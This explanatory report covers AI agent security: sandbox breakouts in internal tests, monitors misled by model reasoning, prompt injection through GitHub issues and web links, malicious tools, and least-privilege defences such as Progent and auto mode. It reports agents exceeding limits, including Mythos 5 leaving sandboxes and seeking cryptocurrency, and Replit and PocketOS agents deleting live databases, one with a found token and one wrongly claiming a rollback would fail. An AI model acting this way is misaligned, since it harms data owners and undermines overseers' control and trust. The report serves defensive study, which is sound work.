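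The harness did limit the fetch tool, however. A shortened link redirects to another address, so a harness that checks only the address the model supplies doesn't apply its rule to the page that finally loads. The remedy, as with links in Cowork's mounted folders, is to follow the link first and then check where it leads. The shortening service is also another indirect path, because the agent goes through it to reach a destination that the tool's limit was meant to control.

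Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That removes the problem from those tests but makes them less like the work that agents do for customers. It can't solve the problem for internal use, where employees often want an agent to read live pages.

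### Operational failure or alignment failure

People who study these incidents disagree about whether to blame the way organisations ran the tests or the models' alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend). In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure". At the end of August it described a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: biased reasoning about whether the internet was real, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. In September it withdrew part of the July account because that account had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

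Commentators disagree in a similar way. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the events to a misconfiguration, not to a model's decision to break out. Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET* agrees that the engineering failure was ordinary, but treats the behaviour that followed as out of the ordinary.

Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended, which supports the operational explanation. The testers had also told the models something false, set no limits on where to search, and in one case provided an exit that didn't work. A human contractor in the same position might have made some of the same mistakes, but probably wouldn't have looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, as Mythos 5 did while trying to register an account.

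However, models behaved very differently from one another in similar conditions. In AISI's tests, one of 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol went out of scope, compared with nine of 43 runs of Mythos 5. That comparison is rough because some agents picked up what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent. Anthropic's replications are more systematic. In one scenario, a flawed test had no solution within its scope, and Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system. In another, a model could not finish an ordinary programming task without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Language models simulated the environment in both scenarios.

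| Model | Severely harmful action in the flawed test | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 stands out in the first column. Anthropic also names it as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but in the company's own figures Sonnet 4.6 tried more often. Newer models try to leave the sandbox less often, whereas harmful actions in the flawed test show no steady trend, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.6. The absolute rates are hard to interpret because the software that ran the scenarios was designed to provoke bad behaviour. Whenever Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful, it correctly described the environment as simulated in its reasoning.

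Experiments that change only the training give the best evidence that alignment matters. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, and none of the eight models in the table carried it out. A model that Anthropic then tested, after deliberately training it on tasks that rewarded cheating, attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs. Anthropic also disclosed that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with tasks designed to teach a model to respect boundaries. It released the version trained without those tasks, partly because employees found it more usable, and now regards leaving them out as a mistake.

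Later models did better on a related test. Anthropic ran its models through twelve simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, and a language model scored each run from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 averaged about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. Both newer models still had a few runs with high scores, and Anthropic does not fully understand what causes the bias. Developers run tests by the thousand, so even a model that overstepped its limits in only 1% of runs would do so about ten times in every 1,000.

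Both explanations are right about Anthropic's incidents, since either a sealed network or a model that stopped at the first real system would have prevented most of the harm. Neither fits the other two cases as neatly. OpenAI had blocked direct access and its agents defeated the controls, but its staff also let a compromised test continue in June. AISI had no leak to repair, so the models' behaviour counts for more there. The difference matters when designing the next test because a tester can check a network before the run begins, but can know only how often even the best of these models stays within the test's limits.

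### The safeguards that the tests left out

All of the cybersecurity runs lacked protections that customers' agents normally have, so they are poor evidence of how often a released product would do the same. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments on how often a model would attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, running the same model with the production harness and system prompt reduced the rate by a factor of more than 100. A developer who reports only what the bare model did has tested a different system from the one that customers use. Good results from the product are also weak evidence about the risk inside a laboratory that runs the bare model.

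Anthropic tested its own safeguards on the records of its first three incidents. The classifiers that screen its released models for cyberattacks would have blocked every run within the first 7,000 tokens (word fragments). This early blocking is less impressive because the instructions openly described an attack, so the classifiers would have prevented the test from starting. When Anthropic scored only the agents' actions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of turns in each record.

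A second safeguard, which reviews actions in Claude Code when no person is approving them, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. It would have denied only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked like a normal exercise, which the safeguard's instructions allow.

Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads records after the fact. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning described the internet as simulated and the monitor treated that as true. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The monitor was meant to check the model, but its output depended on text the model had written, which put the model inside what the Department of Defense calls the trusted computing base. Removing the reasoning is not a complete fix, though, since the monitor caught the research model's incident only because that model had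 written about the harm it was causing. A monitor could judge each record both with and without the reasoning and alert someone if it flagged either version, but this would probably raise more false alarms.

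## Capability scoping: what each tool and credential permits

The harness makes the office assistant's payments from outside the sandbox, using the firm's bank token, so the sandbox does not limit them. The limit has to come from the grant behind the tool, the permission that the token and the harness together provide. A grant covers certain resources and operations, and its form determines who can use it and whether the owner can narrow it, pass it on or take it back.

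### A compiler with two sources of authority

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a compiler destroyed the billing records of Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers in the late 1970s. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on its own use, and to let it save them, the engineers gave it permission to write to any file in its home directory, which also held the billing file. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because the compiler had permission to write there.

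Hardy found no good way to fix the problem within the compiler. The compiler could refuse file names in its home directory, but some customers might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files in the directory were sensitive too. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the engineers added the new permission. The engineers then gave programs a way to declare which of two authorities they were using, but soon some programs needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the system's rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

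He says the fault arose because the compiler had authority from both the company and the customer and could not keep the two apart. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this ambient authority, which is authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". An agent that works under an employee's login has ambient authority to do everything the employee may do. Its requests don't indicate which of those permissions it means to use, or for what purpose.

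Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities, each of which would both identify a file and permit writing to it. The compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to change the billing file would have no capability for it, so he could not express the harmful request.

### The assistant as a confused deputy

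When the assistant pays the account listed in a forged email, the forger supplies only the account number. The authority to pay comes from the firm's token, which the harness attaches and the bank accepts as valid. As at Tymshare, one party chose the target, but the action used another party's authority.

Stricter checks on the caller's identity would not help. The bank could demand better proof that the request came from the firm, and the harness could confirm that it came from the assistant during the employee's session. Both checks would pass, because the request does come from the firm's assistant and the forger never contacts the bank.

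With a payment tool built on capabilities, the model could only choose from stored grants, not enter an account number. When the owner approved the caterer, the harness would store a grant to pay that account up to 2,000 euros a month. For a single payment tool, a rule that checks account numbers against an approved list would work almost as well. Hardy's experience suggests that such rules become harder to maintain as tools and exceptions multiply, because a new permission in one place can make correct code unsafe in another.

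The harness should also keep the grants away from the model. Miller and colleagues note that some systems represent a capability as a string of bits, which can be sent anywhere data can. An access token in the context would be such a string, and injected text could lead the model to copy it into an email. If the model handles only the label "caterer", an outsider gains nothing from seeing it.

Capabilities do not prevent every attack of this kind, however. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), define when a program is free of them. For everything the attacker wants to change, at least one of two conditions must hold:

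1. Its final value is the same whatever the attacker does.
2. The attacker could have written that value directly, with his own authority.

The payment to the forger fails both conditions. Capabilities block attacks in which the attacker supplies the reference to the target, as the Tymshare customer did. But Rajani and colleagues show that capabilities do not block attacks in which the deputy already holds the reference and the attacker influences only what the deputy writes, or which of two actions it takes. An email that falsely raises the caterer's bill from 900 to 1,900 euros would cause an overpayment through a valid grant.

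Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities are sufficient if trusted code never holds a reference to anything the attacker wants to change but cannot change himself. They concede that this restriction makes their language useless for nearly all practical purposes. An office assistant under this restriction could not pay anyone. Their less restrictive solution tracks where each value came from, which is a form of information-flow control.

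### How finely current grants divide authority

Many online services issue access tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise a program without giving it her password. Each token carries scopes, which usually permit a kind of operation across a whole account. One scope might let the assistant read mail and another let it send mail, but few services offer a scope for sending mail only to suppliers. A 2023 extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a token carry structured details, such as the amount of a payment and the recipient's account. An attacker could do very little with a token for one payment of 900 euros to the caterer. But the bank would have to support such tokens, and someone would have to approve each one.

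Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 as a standard way for a harness to list and call the tools that a server offers. The protocol's version of 28 July 2026 requires the servers that issue tokens to implement OAuth 2.1, a consolidated edition of the OAuth standard. It also describes how these servers should identify the program asking for access. For example, the program can publish a description of itself or register automatically. These methods identify the program, but not the source of the text that led it to make a request.

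The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), which sets out the previous version's rules, makes authorisation optional and applies it at the level of the connection. A token determines whether a program may send requests to a tool server. The scopes defined by the server's developer determine whether the token can permit reading an invoice without also permitting payment, and whether it limits who can be paid. The rules require each token to name the server it is for and forbid that server from passing it to another service. Tabata's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) explains that such details matter because one request may involve a user, an application, several servers and the services behind them, sometimes in different organisations.

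These protocol rules for remote servers do not cover a local server that exchanges text directly with the harness. Such a server takes its credentials from its environment (the settings it inherits from the program that started it), so it tends to have ambient authority.

Anthropic says Claude Cowork gives each session its own token, with fewer permissions than the user's. Anthropic can revoke this token without affecting the user's. Miller and colleagues describe a similar technique from 1974. Alice gives Bob access to Carol through a forwarder, which passes on his messages and which Alice can later switch off. Anyone Bob has shared the forwarder with then loses access too. With a session token, the owner of the firm could stop the assistant after a bad payment while the employee carried on working.

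Keeping a credential in the harness allows the finest control, because the harness receives every tool call with its arguments and can apply a rule to any of them. But someone has to write those rules, and the credential itself may still be broad. If the firm's bank token permits any payment, a single mistake in the harness exposes the whole account, and a narrower token would limit the damage.

| Form of grant | Operations it can separate | Arguments it can limit | Effect of revoking it |
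|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's own login | None | None | Locks the employee out too |
| Token with ordinary scopes | Those the service defines | Usually none | Stops the program that holds it |
| Token with structured details | Those the service supports | Payee, amount and others the service supports | Cancels one specific permission |
| MCP token | Those the server's developer defines | Those the server's developer checks | Disconnects the agent from one server |
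| Session token | Those its issuer allows | Usually none | Ends one session's access |
| Credential held by the harness | Every tool call | Any that a developer writes a rule for | Stops every tool that uses it |

### Public text and private repositories

In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs disclosed a case in which a broad token let an agent leak private data. The agent used GitHub's official tool server, which lets agents read and change code repositories on a user's behalf. Invariant's researchers connected the agent to an account with one public repository and several private ones, then asked it to look at the public repository's issues, which are notes where anyone can report a problem. One issue contained injected instructions. The agent read the private repositories and put information from them, including personal details, into a proposed change to the public repository,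 where anyone could see it.

The agent's token let it read and write all the user's repositories, so every call was within its permissions. Invariant concluded that the server's code was not at fault and that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing the server alone. That is largely right, although GitHub already offered tokens limited to chosen repositories, and a token limited to the public one would have prevented this leak. Invariant staged the attack on repositories it had prepared, so the case shows what the agent's authority allowed. It is not known how many users had given their agents equally broad tokens.

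The remedy is harder for a developer who works with both private and public repositories. Invariant recommended limiting the agent to one repository per session, which prevents the leak but also rules out legitimate tasks that need two. A scoped token that permits both reading private code and writing to a public project cannot prevent the agent from doing one after the other.

### What an installed tool inherits

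A tool may also have more authority than its job requires because of where it runs. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies malicious tools that users install on their own computers. Such a tool normally receives the user's request and the agent's history only if the agent passes them as arguments. But it inherits the agent's other privileges, including access to files that hold the agent's memory, its documents and the user's credentials. If the office assistant's harness kept the bank token in an ordinary file, a tool for reading invoices could read the token too.

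Scanning tools before installation offers limited protection. Hu and colleagues tested six detectors on 1,300 purely malicious tools and on 5,727 real tools with malicious code added. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs, missed nearly all of them. Cisco's scanner for agent tools rarely raised a false alarm, but it missed every tool that planted false records in an agent's memory or document store. A combined scanner that raised an alarm whenever any of the six did missed about 26% of the purely malicious tools and 8% of the altered ones. It also flagged about 66% of 1,147 harmless code repositories.

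The combined scanner's overall accuracy was 81.4%. A scanner that flagged everything would have scored about 86%, because about 86% of the test samples were malicious. Malicious tools are presumably much rarer in a public directory. If one tool in 100 were malicious and the scanner's error rates stayed the same, only about 1.4% of the flagged tools would be malicious.

The firm would do better to run each tool as a separate program, with its own sandbox and only the credential it needs. A malicious invoice reader could still report a false account number, but it could not reach the bank token or the assistant's memory.

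### Remote tools that change after approval

A remote tool runs on its supplier's server, so it does not inherit access to the employee's files and has only the arguments and credentials that the harness sends. But the supplier can alter it after approval, as happened with the invoice service in June. Anthropic notes that a local tool is easier to check because a firm can read its code and pin its version. Hu and colleagues add that scanners cannot analyse the code of a tool available only as a remote service.

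Anthropic continually reviews the tools in its own directory. It advises treating any other remote tool as untrusted and testing it first on fake data, in an environment where it can do little harm. A test shows only how the tool behaves at the time. The harness could also store the tool's description and list of arguments at approval, and ask the owner to approve the tool again if either changes. This would detect an invoice service that began to request bank passwords, but not one that began to keep copies of the invoices. A firm using the service would get more lasting protection by sending it only the invoices it needs and giving it a token that expires soon.

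### The hijacked tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. According to Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, the attacker had apparently compromised an engineer's laptop, got into a service container and submitted unauthorised withdrawals. Binance found no evidence that the private keys to its wallets had leaked. The thieves may not have needed the keys, because they had reached a service that could authorise transactions for them.

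Binance gave a fuller account on 3 November. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that the operation began in June. The hackers compromised two software engineers' computers through a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement, then used a third engineer's computer for the theft. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) adds that they used a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools. Apart from the use of that AI tool, the reported steps did not require AI.

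The decisive permission was the power to submit withdrawals, but it is less clear how much of that power the AI tool had. Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) notes that the sequence of events is still subject to investigation and independent review, and that Binance's account does not establish that an AI independently planned or carried out the theft.

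The remedy depends on the tool's permissions. If the tool acted under an engineer's login, someone who controlled his computer may have gained speed from it but little new authority. Binance's priority would then be to reduce what that login permits. If the tool had its own credentials, and they permitted more than the engineer's, it was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, and Binance would need to limit it to the permissions of whoever was using it.

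*Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance rebuilt systems and revoked credentials linked to the affected engineers after the attack. AsiaOne reports that the hackers were still taking cryptocurrency nearly four hours after the first theft, while Binance was trying to freeze withdrawals. Revoking a credential takes time even after someone notices an attack. A cap on how much a service can withdraw in an hour would limit the loss in the meantime.

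### Whose identity the agent uses

A service that receives an agent's request has to attribute it to someone. Anthropic asks whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user and inherit the user's permissions, and suggests that the answer may be a blend of the two.

Letting the assistant use the employee's identity is simple, and she cannot use the assistant to exceed her own permissions. But the assistant then has ambient authority over everything she is permitted to do. The bank's records also attribute payments to her that she may never have seen, which makes it harder to establish who decided what.

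An assistant with its own identity can have narrower permissions and separate log entries, and the owner can disable it without locking anyone out. But if several people share it, one of them could use it to get information they aren't allowed to see. Suppose the assistant can read the payroll file because the bookkeeper needs summaries of it. A temporary worker who isn't allowed to open the file could ask for the same summary. If the harness checked only the assistant's identity, it would allow the request, just as Tymshare's operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills.

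One way to combine the two is to allow only what both parties may do:

allowed actions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

Under this rule, the harness would block the temporary worker's request and still answer the bookkeeper's. Token Exchange, a 2020 OAuth extension, already lets a token name both a person and the program acting for her. But the rule would not have prevented the GitHub leak, because the user was entitled to take every step and her token gave the agent the same rights.

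NIST is examining these questions in a project on agent identity and authorisation. Its February 2026 concept paper covers how to handle authority that a person delegates to an agent, and how to set minimal permissions when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. Anthropic, which refers developers to the project, also calls for common identity standards. The office assistant would benefit from such standards because it deals with a bank, a mail provider and an invoice service. If any of these cannot process a token that names both the employee and the assistant, the firm may have to use her ordinary login there instead.

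## Least privilege: how much authority a task needs

An assistant that works under an employee's ordinary login can do far more than any one task requires. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege: every user and program should hold only the privileges that its job needs. The principle limits the damage from accidents and errors as well as from attacks. If A is the set of actions a program may take and N is the set its task needs, the excess authority is

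E = A ∖ N

which contains every action in A that is not in N. Least privilege means making E as small as possible without removing anything from N.

An engineer who writes a payroll program can work out N from the code. With an agent, nobody knows N when the task begins, because the user describes the task in ordinary language and the model chooses the steps as it goes. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose user asks it to carry out the to-do list in an email. At first the agent only needs to search for that email, but after reading the list it also needs to read other messages and post a summary to a chat service. One of those messages contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The to-do list and the injection both reach the agent in a tool result, and both call for a tool it did not need at the start, but a safeguard has to permit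 the first increase in authority and refuse the second.

### Two deleted databases

Excess authority can cause harm even when nobody attacks the agent. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a platform for building software, deleted the live database of an app that the investor Jason Lemkin was building. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing. The blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes Fast Company's account that Lemkin had worked with the agent for nine days and kept both the app and its database on Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told him afterwards that a rollback would not work, but that he recovered the data.

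During the freeze, the agent needed at most permission to read. It could still delete live data, apparently because the freeze was only an instruction. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its system for restoring data and building a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risk to live code. The separation, unlike the freeze, does not depend on the agent following instructions. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said it would prevent such deletions "categorically", according to Tom's Hardware.

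In April 2026, another agent deleted a database with authority that nobody had meant to give it. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using a token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting live data, without asking for confirmation. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single request removed the database and all the backups on the volume. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database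 and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

The task needed access only to the staging environment. The agent's real authority included every credential it could find, so a reviewer who listed only the tools PocketOS had given it would have missed the token. Either a token limited to web domains or a sandbox without the file containing the token would have prevented the deletion. Railway restored the data. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway also widened its policy of a 48-hour delay on deletions and added new guardrails. An agent can still request a deletion, but someone has two days to undo it, which helps even when nobody has worked out what authority a task needs.

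### Rules written for each task

The simplest way to set an agent's authority is to give it a fixed role. IBM's *AI agent security best practices guide* applies role-based permissions, which many firms already use for employees, to agents. The office assistant might have a bookkeeping role that lets it read invoices and pay suppliers. This role is easy to check, but it has to cover every task the assistant might do, so the assistant can pay invoices even when it is only summarising them. Shi and colleagues argue that a policy wide enough for every task is too broad to block attacks, and that a policy for one task is too narrow for any other. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) also warns that a valid credential does not determine which actions an agent may take.

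Progent, the system that Shi and colleagues built, writes a new policy for each task. A policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on its arguments. If the employee asks the assistant to pay the caterer's invoice for 900 euros, one rule could be

allow pay_invoice when payee = "caterer" and amount ≤ 900

The harness checks every tool call against the policy before running it. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and the harness blocks any call that matches no rule. A rule can also stop the agent or refer a blocked call to the user.

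A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. After each tool call, a language model judges whether the policy may need to change. It does this without seeing the call's result, so hostile text in that result cannot affect the judgment. If a change may be necessary, the model then writes a new policy with the result in view. Ordinary software compares the old policy, P, with the new one, P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the harness adopts P′ automatically only when

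A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that P′ allows nothing that P did not. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, makes the comparison. Every other change is an expansion and needs approval, either from a person or under a setting chosen in advance. An injection may fool the model that writes the policies, but it cannot add a permission unless the approver accepts it.

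The value of this guarantee depends on how broad the first policy is. If the employee writes only "pay the caterer", the first policy may have to allow payment to any account, because the model does not yet have the account number. Suppose the assistant then reads a forged email with new bank details. A policy that allows payment only to the forger's account is narrower than the first one, so the harness would adopt it without anyone's approval. The firm could prevent this by putting the owner's rule against paying a new payee without approval in what Shi and colleagues call a generic policy. This is a fixed set of rules that applies to every task and overrides the policies written for each.

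On AgentDojo, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark for agent security, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both, agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, ran the agents and wrote the policies, and the approver accepted every expansion to imitate a careless user. Without any updates, the first policy cut the success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules that the model wrote before reading any hostile text. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments to just anyone. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so such a reviewer would have little to do after the first policy.

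*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that hostile tool results could cause an update to loosen the rules. The solver would flag any loosening, but the approver might still accept it. Progent also checks only tool calls, so it cannot stop an injection that makes the assistant give the employee a false summary of the caterer's contract. It also cannot stop attacks that need no extra permission. Shi and colleagues excluded two such attacks from their AgentDojo tests, both of which steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. They also assume that the user's request is benign, which was not true of the pasted prompt in Anthropic's phishing exercise.

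### Trimming the data in each call

A permitted call can still carry more data than the tool needs. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) describe a user who asks about the weather near their oncologist. The agent sends the weather service the name and street address of a cancer hospital, although the service needs only the city. A rule like Progent's can allow the call, which reveals the hospital, or block it, which leaves the user without a forecast. Li and Xu's software rewrites the call instead.

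They first measured how often models overshare by giving 20 everyday requests containing personal details to three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Between 81% and 88% of the resulting tool calls included sensitive data that the tool did not need. When asked to email a manager about a day off, all three models mentioned the user's anxiety and panic attacks. Explicit privacy instructions lowered the rate to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude, but only to 76% for Llama.

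ToolMinimize looks for sensitive items in a call's arguments and checks the tool's definition to see which fields it requires. It can then delete an unnecessary item, make it less precise, shorten it or replace it with a stand-in. Li and Xu measure the result with a privacy cost, summed over all the items in a call:

PC = Σ S × E × N

S is the item's sensitivity, from 1 to 4. E is the exposure, from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company with no data agreement. N is 1 if the item is unnecessary and 0 if the tool needs it. In the weather request, the hospital's name scores 4 and its street address and postcode score 3 each, for a total of 10. Once the software reduces the location to the city, the total is 0.

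In 307 tool calls from live models, ToolMinimize reduced the privacy cost by 81.2% to 92.0% and typically took less than two milliseconds per call. Every rewritten call was still valid, but when Li and Xu ran 20 tasks to completion against simulated services, only 16 gave equivalent results. The other four were map requests from which ToolMinimize had removed a necessary address.

The reduction also counts only the items the software detects. Its basic version found 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers. If it removed 90% of those it found, about 61% of all unnecessary identifiers would still go out. The basic version also treats the body of an email as necessary, so it would leave the office assistant's messages to the caterer unchanged. An optional language model can judge each detail in such text, but it adds about 0.8 seconds to a call. Li and Xu designed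 ToolMinimize for suppliers that might keep or resell what they receive, and they leave prompt injection to other defences.

### Dangerous combinations of powers

Some permissions are far more dangerous together than separately. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect private data and send it out, as happened in EchoLeak and in the leak from private GitHub repositories. Willison distrusts filters that catch 95% of attacks and concludes that people who combine tools themselves can stay safe only by avoiding having all three together.

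Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta recommends that an agent have at most two of these properties in one session:

1. It can process untrustworthy inputs.
2. It can access sensitive systems or private data.
3. It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval. Meta's third property covers sending data out, as Willison's does, but also changes such as payments and deletions.

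The office assistant breaks both rules because it reads strangers' emails, has access to the firm's files and bank account, and can send mail and make payments. The owner could remove any one of these powers, but each removal would have a drawback.

| Power to remove | What the firm would change | What the firm would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Let the assistant read mail only from known senders, and end its web research | Replies to new customers and research on new suppliers |
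| Private data and systems | Take away the mailbox, shared folder and bank access | Nearly all the assistant's work, including comparing invoices with quotes |
| Outside action | Have an employee confirm every message and payment | Unattended work |

The first option is also unreliable because an attacker could take over the caterer's mail account. Meta suggests that an agent can sometimes change its powers during a session instead. For example, the assistant could research caterers on the web, then permanently lose its outside connections before opening the firm's files.

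Critics object that useful agents often need all three powers. Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, argues that people underestimate how much the trifecta restricts agents. His examples include invoices, supplier documents and email, which are all common in offices. Meta concedes that some highly sought-after uses will be hard to fit within its rule, such as background work where human approval is disruptive. The critics are right that avoiding the combination rules out some useful work, but its usefulness doesn't make it safer. A firm can preserve more of that work by restricting only part of a power. In one of Meta's examples, an email agent may write to trusted recipients freely but needs a person to check messages to anyone else. Similarly, the office assistant could pay known suppliers freely but need a person to check payments to new ones.

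Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, considers outside communication the easiest of the trifecta's three parts to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began reaching ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits outgoing network requests for this reason. But a tool for reading can also send data. Claude's web tool was meant to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, yet it could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Researcher Ayush Paul built a site where the agent's choice of links revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on the pages it opens.

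Willison also objects in *New prompt injection papers* that an agent with untrusted inputs and the power to change things can do harm without any private data. One of the rule's authors at Meta agreed and called the rule a minimum. The rule also does little about an agent's own mistakes. The Replit and PocketOS deletions involved no attacker, and an agent with only the second and third properties could delete a database while fully complying with the rule. Meta says the rule does not cover mistakes or excessive privileges, among other risks, and calls the rule a supplement to least privilege.

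### Approval at the last moment

Saltzer and Schroeder use the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is necessary. A permission prompt gives a person that chance for a single action. The person grants authority as late as possible, when they can see the exact tool call and nobody has to predict N. If people read every prompt carefully, this would come close to perfect least privilege.

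In practice, users approve almost every permission request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate in Claude Code at 97%, up from an earlier 93%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high rate does not by itself prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer with real data to lose might pay more attention.

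However, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts, and almost half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without one. Many of these rules are broad enough to allow nearly any command. Such a rule turns approval for one action into the standing authority that prompts were supposed to make unnecessary.

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a language model reviews actions in place of the user. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file reads and edits inside the project folder normally skip this review. For riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so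 the agent cannot argue for an action. It also does not receive tool results, so injected text in a web page does not reach it directly. A fast first check leans towards blocking, and a slower second check examines only the actions the first one flags. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode's reviewer caught the mismatch. In its first published tests, the reviewer caught 83% of 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misclassified something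 the user had said as permission. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

In the newer experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw. This does not necessarily mean it had improved, because those commands were dangerous by design, while the 52 earlier actions came from real work.

The effect of such rates depends on how many actions are risky. If r is the share of risky actions, m the share of those that the reviewer misses and f the share of harmless actions it blocks, then over 1,000 actions

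missed = 1,000 × r × m

wrongly blocked = 1,000 × (1 − r) × f

The table assumes three values of r and uses 0.4% for f. The column for a person uses the testers' miss rate of 86.4%.

| Assumed share of risky actions | Risky actions in 1,000 | Auto mode misses, at 17% | Auto mode misses, at 11% | A person misses | Auto mode wrongly blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.86 | 4.0 |
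| 1% | 10 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 8.6 | 4.0 |
| 5% | 50 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 43 | 3.8 |

If 1% of actions are risky, auto mode lets through one or two of the ten risky actions in every 1,000, while a person as inattentive as the testers lets through eight or nine. If only 0.1% are risky, more than four in five of the actions it blocks are safe. Auto mode can do much worse on unclear requests. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81% in a stress test of 128 ambiguous scenarios. A single missed action deleted the PocketOS database, so a firm that relies on automatic review still has to limit what one action can do.

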